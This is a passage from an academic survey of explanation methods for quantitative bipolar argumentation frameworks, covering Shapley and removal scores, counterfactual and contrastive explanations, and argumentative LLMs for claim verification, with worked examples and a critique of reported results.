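A set's score can also differ in sign from its members' scores. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two arguments each lower the topic but together raise it. Such cases are easy to construct. Suppose someone objects that the residence is too quiet to make friends in. One reply is that it has a bar, and another is that the rugby club lives there. Each reply weakens the objection but also gives a student who wants some quiet a reason to go elsewhere.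 Under DF-QuAD, let the residence and the objection start at 1 and each reply at 0.5. The residence ends at 0.1875 with both replies, 0.25 with only one, and 0 with neither. Each reply therefore scores −0.0625, but the pair scores +0.1875. A reader who saw only the separate scores would think that the student should ignore both replies, which would reduce the residence to 0.

Naudot and colleagues also extend the other scores to sets. Their Shapley version treats the set as a single player, and a more general one divides all the arguments into groups, such as one for each person in a debate. For gradients, they take the largest gradient in the set, which helps someone who can strengthen only one argument and wants to pick the most effective. They also tested whether, when two sets have scores of the same sign, the score of their union always has that sign too. Of the scores they studied,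 this property holds only for the largest gradient, because it doesn't account for how the members interact. I don't think this counts against the other scores, since arguments can have a different effect together than separately, as the bar and the rugby club do.

Al Anaissy and colleagues prefer to score a set by adding up its members' scores. They extend the 2017 Shapley measure by multiplying the values of the attacks along each path to the topic. A path counts as positive if it has an even number of attacks and negative if it has an odd number. For the residence, D would get 0.188 × 0.059 = 0.011 and E, with two paths, 0.022, while B and C would get −0.059 each. These numbers are very different from the Shapley scores in the first results table, so readers need to know which measure "based on Shapley values" produced a score.

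They compared this measure with their revised removal measure on nine principles. Under three of the four semantics they studied, the Shapley-based measure satisfied all nine, and the removal measure satisfied all except Balanced Impact, which requires scores to add up. Under the fourth, called the counting semantics, both measures also failed two principles about ignoring unconnected arguments, because that semantics itself lets unconnected arguments affect each other. (Delobelle and Villata had claimed that their original measure satisfied Balanced Impact under the counting semantics, but a counterexample shows that it doesn't.)

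Most of the nine principles are mild, so satisfying all of them is less decisive than it sounds. One requires the empty set to have no impact, and another requires that renaming the arguments make no difference. The main disagreement is about Balanced Impact, which Al Anaissy and colleagues acknowledge rules out cases where arguments gain force by accumulating. It makes scores easier to read by excluding such cases, including that of D and E.

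The example is a city council debate on whether to keep diesel cars in the city centre. One councillor wants a ban and says health and the climate justify the expense. A second offers to subsidise tradespeople and build charging stations. A third objects that tradespeople can't afford new vehicles, that electric cars are impractical and that the city has no money. Under a semantics without base scores, the removal measure gives the first councillor −0.5, the second −0.08 and the third 0.25. The Shapley-based measure gives −0.32, −0.065 and 0.2.

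The ranking is the same and seems fair, but the −0.5, like the scores from intrinsic removal, is calculated as if no one outside the set had replied to the call for a ban. In the actual debate, the case for diesel cars ends at about 0.69. It would end at 1 without the first councillor's arguments, so their actual effect was about −0.31. A newspaper reporting who influenced the debate most should use that figure.

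### Scoring a single attack or support

An argument can affect the topic through several attacks or supports, and a single score for the argument doesn't show how much each one contributes. The same three ideas can be used to score these attacks and supports, which are the arrows in the graph. An arrow's removal score is the topic's strength with the arrow minus the topic's strength without it. Its Shapley score is the average effect of adding the arrow, taken over all orders in which the arrows could be added.

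This is helpful for E, because the half-price offer at the Ritz refutes only one of its two claims. Deleting E lowers A to 0.281, while deleting only E's attack on C lowers it to 0.328. Each of E's two attacks has a removal score of 0.055. Together they come to 0.109, but E's own score is 0.102, so the scores for arrows don't simply split up the score for the argument. The gap is smaller with Shapley values, which give each attack 0.036 and E 0.071.

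Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024), in *Applying Attribution Explanations in Truth-Discovery Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, noticed the same mismatch in a larger graph and left the exact relationship between the two kinds of score for future work. They point out that scores for arrows give more detail. However, these scores make a longer list, because a graph usually has more arrows than arguments.

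### What Shapley scores cost

Removal scores take little computation. Naudot and colleagues count two calculations of the topic's strength for each score, one with the argument and one without. A gradient also takes about two if a program estimates it by changing the base score slightly. A Shapley score takes two for every possible set of arguments that could arrive before X, and the number of sets doubles with each argument added to the graph. The accommodation framework has six arguments besides A, so there are 2⁵ = 32 sets for each score. With 31 arguments besides the topic, there would be 2³⁰, or more than a billion.

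There are several ways to reduce the computation. Without changing the other scores, a program can leave out arguments like G that have no path to the topic. It can also treat natural groups of arguments, such as those from the same speaker, as single players. Al Anaissy and colleagues argue that their own measure takes less computation because it considers only sets of attacks on the same argument, so the work depends on how many attackers an argument has, not on the size of the graph. Their measure is a different score, though, as the residence example shows. The most common solution is to average over a sample of the orders, which introduces error.

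### Deciding which websites to believe

The sampling error is easy to see in Yin and colleagues' truth-discovery example. Truth discovery means deciding which sources to trust and which claims to believe when sources contradict each other. The two decisions depend on each other because trustworthy sources make a claim more credible, and credible claims make their source more trustworthy.

In the example, eleven sources make six claims about an exhibition, with two rival claims each about its year, place and theme. Every source and every claim is an argument. A source and its claim support each other, and rival claims attack each other. Sources have a base score of 0.5, which represents no initial opinion, and claims have a base score of 0, so that they are not believed without evidence. The quadratic energy semantics then computes the strengths in repeated rounds, because the graph has many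 loops.

The topic argument is that the theme was art. Four sources claim this, and one of them also dates the exhibition to 1962.

| Argument | Removal | Shapley (from 1,000 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| The source that says both art and 1962 | 0.084 | 0.285 |
| The three other sources that say art, each | 0.067 | 0.256 to 0.259 |
| The claim that the year was 1962 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| The three sources that give another year, each | −0.002 | about −0.001 |
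| The rival claim about the theme | −0.00001 | −0.010 |

Both methods pick out the same four sources, as expected. The third row shows a less obvious effect. The year of an exhibition has no bearing on its theme, but another source also gives 1962, which makes the first source look more reliable and so lends some credibility to what it says about art. For the same reason, sources that disagree only about the year slightly weaken the claim about the theme. Few readers would spot this unaided in a graph with 17 arguments and 34 arrows.

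The removal scores of the four main sources are much lower than their Shapley scores because when one source is removed, the others still provide support, as with the ten supporters above. Like B and C in the accommodation framework, the rival claim about the theme has almost no strength by the end, so removing it changes nothing, but it could have done some harm if it had been added before the four sources.

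The support arrow from the art claim back to the source that also gives 1962 has a removal score of 0.023. This means the claim strengthens itself by making its source look more trustworthy. Scores for arguments can't show this circularity, and someone who wanted to challenge the result might well object to it.

Yin and colleagues used sampling because they thought exact Shapley values would take too much computation. This is clearly right for the 34 arrows, which can form about 17 billion sets, but less clear for the 16 arguments besides the topic. Those form only 65,536 sets, which an ordinary computer could probably work through.

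An exact calculation would have been worthwhile. The three other sources that say "art" occupy identical positions in the graph, so their scores should be equal, but sampling gives three different numbers. The scores also add up to 1.064, whereas exact Shapley scores would add up to the topic's final strength minus its base score of 0, which cannot be more than 1. The total error is therefore at least 0.064, which is more than the score of any argument except the four main sources. The paper warns that the signs of scores near zero are unreliable, but considers this harmless because such influences are negligible. That is fair if a reader only wants the top four, but less reassuring for the claim about 1962, the most surprising part of the explanation. However, that claim's removal score, which involves no sampling, is also positive.

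None of these scores would show that three of the four websites had copied the theme from the fourth. All four would still appear in the graph as separate supporters, and each would still get a substantial score.

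## Explaining changes and differences in strength

Attribution scores explain one argument's strength in one version of a framework. Someone who wants to contest a decision may need to know, for example, why a recommendation changed since last week, what would have got a loan approved, or why a doctor prefers one treatment to another. These questions all involve comparisons, and researchers have developed a different kind of explanation for each.

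### Why did the ranking change?

In *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2024) compare a framework before and after an update. They call two topic arguments strength-inconsistent if the update changes their order by strength, including when it creates or breaks a tie.

In their example, an agent decides whether to buy or sell a commodity. For simplicity, an argument's final strength is its base score plus the strengths of its supporters minus the strengths of its attackers, with no upper limit. At first, the base scores are 1 for buying, 5 for selling, and 1 for a market condition that supports buying and attacks selling. Buying ends with a strength of 2 and selling with 4, so the agent sells.

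The update then makes three changes. The condition's base score rises to 2. A new objection to selling appears, with a base score of 3. A new report, with a base score of 1, attacks the condition and supports the objection. Buying now ends at 2 and selling at 0, so the agent buys. To find out which changes were responsible, we can apply them in every combination:

| Changes applied | Buying | Selling |
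|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| Condition | 3 | 3 |
| Objection | 2 | 1 |
| Report | 1 | 5 |
| Condition and objection | 3 | 0 |
| Condition and report | 2 | 4 |
| Objection and report | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 0 |

Kampik and colleagues define three kinds of explanation, each of which is a set of changed arguments:

- A set is sufficient if applying only its changes gives an order different from the original one.
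- A set is counterfactual if it is sufficient and undoing only its changes restores the original order.
- A set is necessary if it is sufficient, shares a member with every other sufficient set, and contains no smaller set that does the same.

The condition and the objection are each sufficient, but only the objection is counterfactual, because undoing it ranks selling first again, while undoing the condition leaves a tie at 1. The necessary set contains both, so at least one of them had to change. An agent who wants to go back to selling should therefore look for a reply to the objection.

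The word "sufficient" is slightly too strong here. The paper informally describes a sufficient set as one that produces the same order as the whole update, but its formal definition only requires that the old order no longer hold. The change in the condition meets the formal definition by producing a tie, which gives the agent no reason to buy.

The three definitions can also fail to show that undoing one of several changes would reverse the result. Suppose the Ritz announces a half-price offer, which attacks E with a strength of 1, and a cancellation removes F, the argument that the hotel is full. Under DF-QuAD, the case for the Ritz (C) rises to 0.5 and the case for the residence (A) falls to 0.188, so the Ritz overtakes the residence. With only the offer, A would still lead by 0.281 to 0.25, and with only the cancellation by 0.328 to 0.25. Undoing either change would therefore put the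 residence back in front, but a student wouldn't learn this from the explanations. The only sufficient explanation without superfluous members contains both changes, and it is also the only minimal counterfactual explanation and the only necessary one. The offer alone can't count as a counterfactual explanation because it isn't sufficient.

Kampik and colleagues prove that a non-empty explanation exists exactly when the order has changed. Their explanations list arguments without assigning them weights, so they are qualitative explanations of a quantitative result. The researchers have published a program that finds these explanations, but did not yet see a way to evaluate the approach in real applications.

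### What would have led to a different result?

An applicant who has just been refused a loan has no earlier version to compare. Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024), in *CE-QArg*, use an example in which approval has a base score of 0.5 and the bank approves the loan if the final strength is at least 0.5. Four other arguments bear on it:

| Argument | Base score | Role | Shapley score |
|---|---|---|---|
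| High salary | 0.3 | supports approval | 0.0975 |
| High risk of layoffs | 0.7 | attacks high salary | −0.04 |
| Poor credit score | 0.6 | attacks approval | −0.34 |
| Many late payments | 0.4 | supports poor credit score | −0.0525 |

Under DF-QuAD, approval ends at 0.165 and the bank refuses. The Shapley scores single out the poor credit score, but they don't show how far it would have to improve. Changing only one base score would not be enough to reverse the refusal. If the base score for poor credit fell to 0, the late payments would still raise that argument to 0.4, and approval would reach only 0.345. If the base score for late payments also fell to 0.09, attack and support would balance and approval would reach exactly 0.5.

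These two new base scores are what Yin and colleagues call a counterfactual explanation, an assignment of base scores that would give the topic argument a desired strength in the same graph. Yin and colleagues distinguish three versions of the problem of finding such an assignment. The strong version requires the exact strength, the approximate version allows a small overshoot, and the weak version, which is all the loan applicant needs, only requires the strength to reach or cross a threshold.

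For graphs without loops, the strong version always has a trivial solution under the usual semantics, which is to give the topic argument the desired strength as its base score and set all other base scores to 0. The applicant would learn that the bank would have approved the loan if it had been inclined to approve it from the start and had ignored their finances, which is true but useless. If the topic's own base score can't be changed, there may be no solution, for instance when nothing is connected to the topic.

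Yin and colleagues therefore look for solutions close to the original base scores. Their algorithm adjusts the scores in small steps. Whether it raises or lowers each score depends partly on whether the paths from that argument to the topic contain an even or an odd number of attacks. If an argument has both kinds of path, as with the review that called the residence lively, counting attacks isn't enough to determine the direction of the change. They tested the algorithm on randomly generated frameworks, not on decisions about people.

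### How strong can the case for the residence get?

With every base score at 0.5, A ends at 0.383. Suppose the student wants it to reach 0.45. If E, the argument about hotel prices, has strength e, then B and C each have strength 0.25 × (1 − e), and

σ(A) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.25 × (1 − e))²

Setting this to 0.45 gives e ≈ 0.795. The student would therefore have to be considerably more confident that both hotels are expensive. Other changes have the same effect:

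| Change that brings A to 0.45 | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|
| Raise A from 0.5 to 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Raise E from 0.5 to 0.795 | 0.295 |
| Raise D and F from 0.5 to 0.795 each | 0.589 |
| Lower B and C from 0.5 to 0.205 each | 0.589 |

The smallest change is the least informative, since it amounts to giving the residence a higher initial score. Staying close to the original scores is therefore not enough to make an explanation good.

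A has no supporters, so under DF-QuAD the other arguments can only lower its strength or leave it at its base score of 0.5. If e rises to 1, B and C drop to 0 and A returns to 0.5, but no change to the other arguments' base scores can raise it further. More evidence about noise, prices or vacancies would therefore be pointless if the student's target is 0.6.

### Asking for a different ranking

In *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026), Kampik and colleagues let a person request a particular ranking of several arguments and specify which arguments are mutable, meaning that an explanation may change their base scores. Leaving A out of the mutable set would rule out the uninformative answer above. A person can also request an exact strength for A, such as 0.45, by adding an unconnected dummy argument with that base score and requesting a tie between the two.

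They measure an explanation by its total change, as in the table above. An explanation with the smallest total change doesn't always exist. In their credit example, acceptance beats rejection if one variable's base score rises by more than 1. A rise of exactly 1 produces a tie, and there is no smallest number above 1. They therefore also accept explanations whose total change is within a chosen margin of the lower limit.

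Under the usual semantics, a requested change in the ranking of two arguments has no explanation if no mutable argument has a path to either. A requested swap also has no explanation if neither argument is mutable and both have exactly the same attackers and supporters. For example, if two rooms in the same building have identical points for and against them, the room that started with the higher base score can never fall behind the other, however much those points change.

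Kampik and colleagues also prove that an explanation exists if all the arguments to be ranked are mutable and have no attackers or supporters, because their base scores can be put in the desired order. This also works if the arguments can't affect each other and other permitted changes can reduce the strength of all their attackers and supporters to zero.

For other cases, the program uses a gradient-based search. It adds up how far each pair of arguments is from the desired order, changes each mutable base score slightly to measure the effect on this total, and then moves the scores in the direction that reduces it. It stops when the total reaches zero or after 100 rounds.

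They tested the search under DF-QuAD on 400 artificial graphs arranged in layers. Every argument in one layer attacks or supports every argument in the next, with equal probability, and the program has to rank the arguments in the last layer. The table shows how often it succeeded:

| Arguments in the graph | Arguments to rank | Only first layer mutable | Only middle layers mutable | All mutable |
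|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 3 | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| 64 | 8 | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| 99 | 3 | 3% | 87% | 100% |
| 104 | 8 | 0% | 24% | 99% |

The number of arguments to rank mattered much more than the size of the graph, which makes sense because three arguments have 6 possible orders and eight have 40,320. The one failure in the last column disappeared when the program had 1,000 rounds. The program also succeeded every time on graphs built to guarantee a solution. Even the slowest setting averaged under eight seconds per graph.

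In the tests with near-perfect results, the program could change the base scores of the arguments it was ranking, which makes those results less impressive. A loan applicant's situation is closer to the column for the first layer, which would hold the facts about the applicant. There, the search found 3 solutions in 400 attempts. Kampik and colleagues suggest that solutions may not exist, that the search may need more rounds, or that it gets stuck.

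DF-QuAD itself is probably part of the reason. An argument in the third layer of the smaller graphs has about 16 attackers and 16 supporters. If each has a strength of 0.5, the attackers and the supporters both combine to 0.99998 and cancel almost completely. Changes in the first layer then hardly affect arguments further up. Real frameworks usually have far fewer arrows, so the search might do better on them, but Kampik and colleagues leave tests on real data for future work.

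### When nobody can make the suggested change

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different, which may be something nobody can change. The loan applicant can't undo late payments or remove the risk of layoffs. The student can't simply decide to raise E to 0.795 either. They can check the hotels' prices, but the prices may turn out to be lower than they thought.

Making only some arguments mutable helps to keep impossible advice out of an explanation, but it may leave nothing to suggest. If the search fails, it is unclear whether the request is impossible or the program just couldn't solve it. A proof of impossibility is more useful. The ceiling of 0.5 shows the student that there is little point in adjusting the arguments already in the graph, so the next step is to add a new one. If the student adds that the residence is a short walk from lectures, and this argument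 supports A with a strength of 0.5, A rises to 0.633. Methods that keep the graph fixed can't suggest adding an argument.

One can also dispute how much an argument matters rather than whether it is true. In *Contestability in Edge-Weighted Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026) give every attack and support a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the strength passed along it. They treat a base score as the prior belief in an argument and a weight as its relevance. A student with no interest in the Ritz could set the weight of C's attack on A to 0, which would raise A to 0.438. Also reducing the weight of B's attack to 0.8 would raise A to exactly 0.45.

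In the film example, a user thinks that a rating of 0.827 is too high and wants 0.3, so the program adjusts the weights to produce that rating. This is reasonable for films because the weights represent the user's own taste. A bank, however, has no reason to let applicants decide how much their late payments matter. When a program works backwards from a desired outcome, its suggestions need independent grounds before they justify changing a decision.

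An explanation that describes a change a person cannot make can still support a complaint. If an applicant would have got the loan had they been of a different race, they cannot act on that explanation, but it is strong evidence of discrimination.

### Why is one argument stronger than another?

Borg and Bex's contrastive explanations look for arguments that help to accept one outcome and reject another. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, do something similar with numbers. A contrastive attribution function gives each argument X a score for its effect on the gap between two topic arguments, P and Q. The versions they study use subtraction:

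contrast(X) = score of X for P − score of X for Q

The scores on the right can be removal, gradient or Shapley scores. A positive result means that X favours P over Q.

Yin and colleagues propose several properties for such a function. Swapping P and Q should only reverse the sign. An argument that affects P but not Q should keep its ordinary score. An argument that affects both equally should get 0, and one with a higher score for P should get a positive number. Contrasts should also add up, so the score for P over R should equal the score for P over Q plus the score for Q over R. Subtraction satisfies all of these properties. Yin and colleagues also prove that, under the usual semantics and for any reasonable attribution score, subtraction is the only way of combining the two scores that satisfies the requirements about swapping, ordinary scores and adding up.

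The choice of attribution score matters for the same reasons as with a single topic argument. Only Shapley contrasts always account for the whole gap, apart from a correction for the effects of P and Q on each other.

For the residence and the John Howard Hotel (A and B), the removal contrasts are 0.227 for E, 0.180 for D, 0.055 for F and −0.055 for C. Price and noise have the highest scores, as they should. But F, the fact that the Ritz is full, also has a positive score, because it defends A against C. Borg and Bex's approach left F out, and someone who asked only about the John Howard would probably prefer that.

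Another difficulty appears in a small example from the paper, where an animal has stripes and eats plants. Both features support "zebra", while eating plants supports "horse" and stripes attack it. With every base score at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives zebra 0.875 and horse 0.5. Yin and colleagues say that an explanation of "why zebra rather than horse?" should highlight the stripes, and the stripes do get a removal contrast of 0.375. But eating plants gets −0.125, although it supports both animals, because it adds only 0.125 to zebra, which the stripes already support, and 0.25 to horse. The gradient and Shapley contrasts for eating plants are also negative. A reader could easily conclude that eating plants is evidence against a zebra.

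### Choosing a treatment

The paper's healthcare case uses an invented graph in which five symptoms and test results affect three diagnoses, which in turn affect three competing treatments. Every base score is 0.5. Under the quadratic energy semantics, the final strengths are 0.356 for antiviral therapy, 0.237 for antibiotics and 0.148 for a bronchodilator.

A patient might ask why the system prefers antivirals to antibiotics. Of the five symptoms and tests, a positive PCR test has the highest Shapley contrast, because it supports the diagnosis of viral pneumonia and attacks that of bacterial pneumonia. A raised white blood cell count hardly affects the score for antivirals, so an ordinary explanation of that score would give it little prominence. But it strongly supports antibiotics and has the most negative contrast. Asthma counts against both treatments about equally, so its contrast is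 close to 0.

The contrasts add up to 0.112, and the correction for the two treatments' effects on each other adds 0.007. Together they make up the full gap of 0.120, allowing for rounding. The blood count is the most useful part of this explanation for a patient who wants a second opinion, because it is the best evidence for the treatment they were not offered.

### Finding a bias that researchers put there

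Yin and colleagues' other case uses COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with assessments of their risk of reoffending. They kept 5,278 African-American and Caucasian defendants and introduced a bias by changing 70% of the African-American defendants' "low" labels to "medium" and about 70% of their "medium" labels to "high". They then trained a small neural network on eight features, including race, and translated it into a QBAF with one argument per neuron.

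The network rated one African-American defendant as medium risk, but as low risk when the researchers changed only the defendant's race. Of the eight features, race had the smallest ordinary gradient score for "medium" in absolute size (−0.0175) but the largest contrast between "medium" and "low" (0.2764). The ordinary scores alone would have given the defendant no reason to suspect that race played a role.

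If the contrast is 0.2764 and the score for "medium" is −0.0175, the subtraction formula gives a score of about −0.294 for "low". Race barely affected "medium", probably because the altered labels moved African-American defendants into that category from below and out of it at the top. The ordinary scores for "low" therefore already contained the evidence of bias, and the contrast helped by including them.

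The researchers found the same pattern in 141 correctly classified test cases. On average, race ranked 5.16 out of eight in the ordinary explanations and 2.62 in the contrastive ones. However, they selected these cases because changing the race changed the prediction from "medium" to "low", so a counterfactual test had already exposed the bias. The result shows that contrasts can make a known bias more visible, but not how often they would reveal an unknown bias or wrongly indicate one. It is also still unclear whether contrasts help people understand a framework better, which Yin and colleagues plan to investigate in user studies.

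## Claim checking and text classification: frameworks built to explain other models

Yin and colleagues had to translate their COMPAS network into an argumentation framework before they could explain it. An explanation that matches the framework exactly can still mislead people if the framework misrepresents the network.

How much this matters depends on what the framework does. In Deep Argumentative Explanations, a neural network makes the prediction and a framework only describes how it did so. In argumentative large language models, a language model writes the arguments, but the framework computes the verdict.

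### Turning a news classifier into a graph

Many explanation methods for neural networks score the inputs but don't show what happens between input and output. Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, tried to explain these intermediate steps too. One of their networks sorts news articles into four topics. It takes in 150 words, and 20 filters scan them for patterns two to four words long. Each filter passes on only its strongest match, and the network combines the 20 results into a probability for each topic.

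The method builds an explanation in three steps:

1. It selects the parts of the network that will become arguments, which here are the words, the filters and the predicted topic.
2. It works out the attacks, supports and strengths using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This technique starts from the output and divides it among the neurons that produced it, according to how much each one contributed. A filter with a positive share supports the topic, and one with a negative share attacks it. The size of the share is the filter's strength. The same procedure links the words to the filters.
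3. It shows the reader only the three strongest supporters and attackers. Each filter appears as a cloud of the phrases from the training articles that activate it most.

Suppose a filter has an activation of 2 and supports "Business" with a strength of 1. Each unit of activation then contributes 0.5 to that strength. If the word "shares" adds 2.4 to the activation and "match" subtracts 0.4, "shares" supports the filter with a strength of 1.2 and "match" attacks it with a strength of 0.2. The difference is 1, which equals the filter's strength. Albini and colleagues chose LRP partly because the strengths always add up in this way. The framework has no base scores, because every strength comes from the network.

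In the main example, the network classifies an article as "Business" with 65% probability. The full graph has 73 arguments, which is why the third step matters. A reader can click on a word cloud to see which words in the article support or attack it.

The choice of technique affects what a graph can show. For a network that classifies images, Albini and colleagues used a different technique that picks out positive influences, and left out attacks for simplicity. The resulting graph can't show evidence against a prediction, even if the network contains some.

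### Faithful to the graph but not to the network

It is easy to check whether an explanation names the three strongest supporters in the graph, but harder to check whether the graph represents the network. Suppose an article contains the phrases "share prices" and "stock markets", and one filter responds almost equally strongly to both. Only the slightly stronger match gets through, so the graph shows "share prices" as the filter's only support. If we delete that phrase from the graph, the filter loses its support. But if we delete it from the article, the filter responds to "stock markets" instead and the prediction hardly changes. An explanation that names "share prices" as the main support therefore describes the graph correctly, even though the network's prediction did not depend on that phrase.

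Albini and colleagues tested faithfulness in another way. They took pairs of similar inputs, such as an article and a machine-translated paraphrase, to which a network gave almost the same probability. The middle layer often behaved differently for the two inputs, with average differences of 19% to 41% across their networks. When they kept only pairs for which the middle layer also behaved similarly, the average difference between the strengths in the two inputs' graphs fell by 32% to 56%.

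The graphs therefore reflect something about the middle layer, which a list of word scores leaves out. This is unsurprising, because the method calculates the strengths from what happens in that layer. A method can also be consistent but wrong, for instance if it always attributes the prediction entirely to "share prices". A stronger test would delete words or switch off filters and compare the effect on the prediction with what the graph implies.

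### What people made of the graphs

Albini and colleagues recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Few had any expertise in machine learning. The researchers first tested whether participants could understand, and whether they agreed with, the arguments in the graphs for news articles.

| Task | Answers that matched the network |
|---|---|
| Choose the topic that goes with a word cloud | over 97% |
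| Choose which of four phrases best fits a word cloud | 65.5% |
| Predict the topic from only the strongest supporting and attacking word clouds | over 80% |
| Choose the topic that goes with a phrase that strongly activated a filter | over 96% |
| Choose which of two words better fits a word cloud | 85% |

Random guessing would score 25% in the second task and 50% in the last, so participants did well throughout. The third result is the most impressive because they predicted the topic without seeing the article.

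The participants also compared these explanations with LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that give each input word a positive or negative score for its effect on the prediction. They rated how easy each explanation was to understand, how much insight it gave into the network and how much trust it inspired. The argumentative explanations scored significantly higher for insight than both alternatives. They also inspired significantly more trust than SHAP, but the difference from LIME was not significant (p = 0.32).

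These ratings don't show that the graphs are faithful. An explanation that displays a hidden layer will probably seem more insightful than one that doesn't, whether or not it represents the layer correctly. The participants didn't have to predict how the network would classify a changed article, which would have tested their understanding of the network.

The study also used only articles that the network had classified with a probability above 95%, because when a less confident prediction comes with an implausible explanation, it is hard to tell whether the network or the explanation is at fault. That reason is sensible, but the cutoff excludes the doubtful predictions that people most need explained, such as the "Business" article in the researchers' example, which had a probability of 65%.

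### Letting the framework decide

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) avoids the gap between framework and model by using the framework itself to decide whether a claim is true. Its system uses separate prompts to get a short argument supporting the claim and another attacking it from a language model, which can decline if it has no convincing argument. The system then prompts the model for its confidence that each argument is valid, from 0% to 100%, and uses this as the argument's base score. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength from these scores, and the system classifies the claim as true if the strength is above 0.5.

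One of their examples is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. Direct prompting and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering, both gave the answer "false". An argumentative system built on the open model Mixtral produced these arguments:

| Argument | Relation to the claim | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler's works were once controversial | supports | 0.85 |
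| There is no access to precise historical records | attacks | 0.70 |

The claim ended with a strength of 0.75, so the verdict was "true".

Support exceeds attack by only 0.15, which would raise a claim with a base score of 0.5 to 0.575. To reach 0.75, this claim must have started at about 0.7 (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.745), so the model had given it a confidence of about 70% before the arguments were counted. The graph accounts for the verdict exactly, but most of the final score comes from the base score, which no argument justifies.

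### Do the arguments make the verdicts more accurate?

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set covers common misconceptions, another requires strategic reasoning, and the third comes from medical exams. The table averages their results over seven language models from 2023 and 2024, which are much weaker than current ones. The argumentative versions in the table use one supporter and one attacker.

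| Method | Misconceptions | Strategic reasoning | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Ask for a confidence in the claim | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| Arguments, with the claim starting at 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| Arguments, with the claim starting at the model's confidence | 74% | 66% | 58% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs comparably to chain-of-thought prompting. This is fair for the version in the last row. But that version starts from the same confidence that the second row uses on its own, so comparing the two rows shows what the arguments add. They raise average accuracy by about one percentage point for two sets of claims and lower it by about one point for the third. When the verdict depends only on the arguments, accuracy is 5 to 7 points lower than with a direct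 question.

Giving each argument its own supporter and attacker, for a total of seven arguments including the claim, made little difference. The problem also remained with a stronger model. GPT-4o answered 85% of the medical questions correctly when asked directly and 83% when the arguments were added to its own confidence, but only 74% when the answer depended on the arguments alone.

### Where the arguments and scores come from

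This system reaches its verdict by applying DF-QuAD to the graph, so the framework accurately shows how the verdict came about, which is an advantage over the news classifier. But the language model that supplies the arguments and base scores is still opaque, so the graph can't explain why an argument got a base score of 0.85 rather than 0.4.

The arguments may not reveal the model's own reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model's explanations of its own answers are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, because the model generates them by the same process as the answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can make users overconfident. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, seeing a model's explanations made it easier to predict what the model would do in other cases. For the best models, the explanations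 corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

An argumentative system doesn't depend on the model's introspection, because an argument affects the verdict whether or not it would have influenced the model in giving its own answer. But an invented fact affects the verdict just as much as a true one with the same base score.

The scoring method also has a large effect on accuracy. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared asking the model for a confidence with three methods that generate ten responses and measure how well they agree. Asking was best in 25 of 36 configurations and never significantly worse than the best method. When the claim started at 0.5, accuracy with the model Gemma 2 on the strategic reasoning claims ranged from 46% to 66% depending on the scoring method. When the claim started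 at the model's own confidence, the range narrowed to 63% to 71%, which again suggests that this starting number accounts for much of the accuracy. Zhou and colleagues used small models and ran each experiment only once.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, trained a model to assign the base scores instead. They always started the claim at 0.5, so the model's unexplained confidence no longer affects the verdict. They also added a third verdict, "uncertain", for strengths between one third and two thirds. During training, the program measured the error in the claim's final strength, traced it back through the DF-QuAD formula and adjusted the scoring model to reduce it. The table shows accuracy with the model Qwen3-8B. For the real-world claims, it gives the average of the accuracies for the three verdicts, because most of these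 claims are false.

| Method | Mixed claims | Real-world claims |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Best model trained to answer directly | 65.9% | 48.5% |
| Arguments, all with a base score of 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% |
| Arguments, with base scores from prompting | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Arguments, with the best trained base scores | 67.7% | 47.1% |

If every argument has a base score of 0.5, the system in effect compares the number of arguments on each side. Asking the model for base scores improved on this by 3 points for the mixed claims and hardly at all for the real-world ones. Learning the base scores through training helped much more, and for the mixed claims it beat the best direct method. Training the model that writes the arguments had a smaller and less consistent effect.

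However, training can change what a base score means. Freedman and colleagues checked whether the scores matched the intended order of arguments that GPT-5 had written to be progressively worse. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, scores from prompting reached 0.878, but the trained scores that gave 67.7% accuracy reached only 0.709. Extra training on ranking and consistency raised agreement to 0.921, but accuracy on the mixed claims fell to 58.4%. Base scores that produce correct verdicts are therefore not necessarily good measures of how convincing the arguments are, so when someone objects that a poor argument has too high a score, the score may no longer be measuring the quality they are objecting to.

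Other researchers try to rely less on one model's assessment of its own arguments. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several language models. *ART* uses a separate model to judge arguments in pairs, and significantly outperformed direct and chain-of-thought prompting. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) extracts arguments from real debates, so a reader can check them against the text. Its scores are based partly on the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced during extraction. But these probabilities measure how predictable the wording was, so a bad argument can still receive a high one.

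### Can a person contest the verdict?

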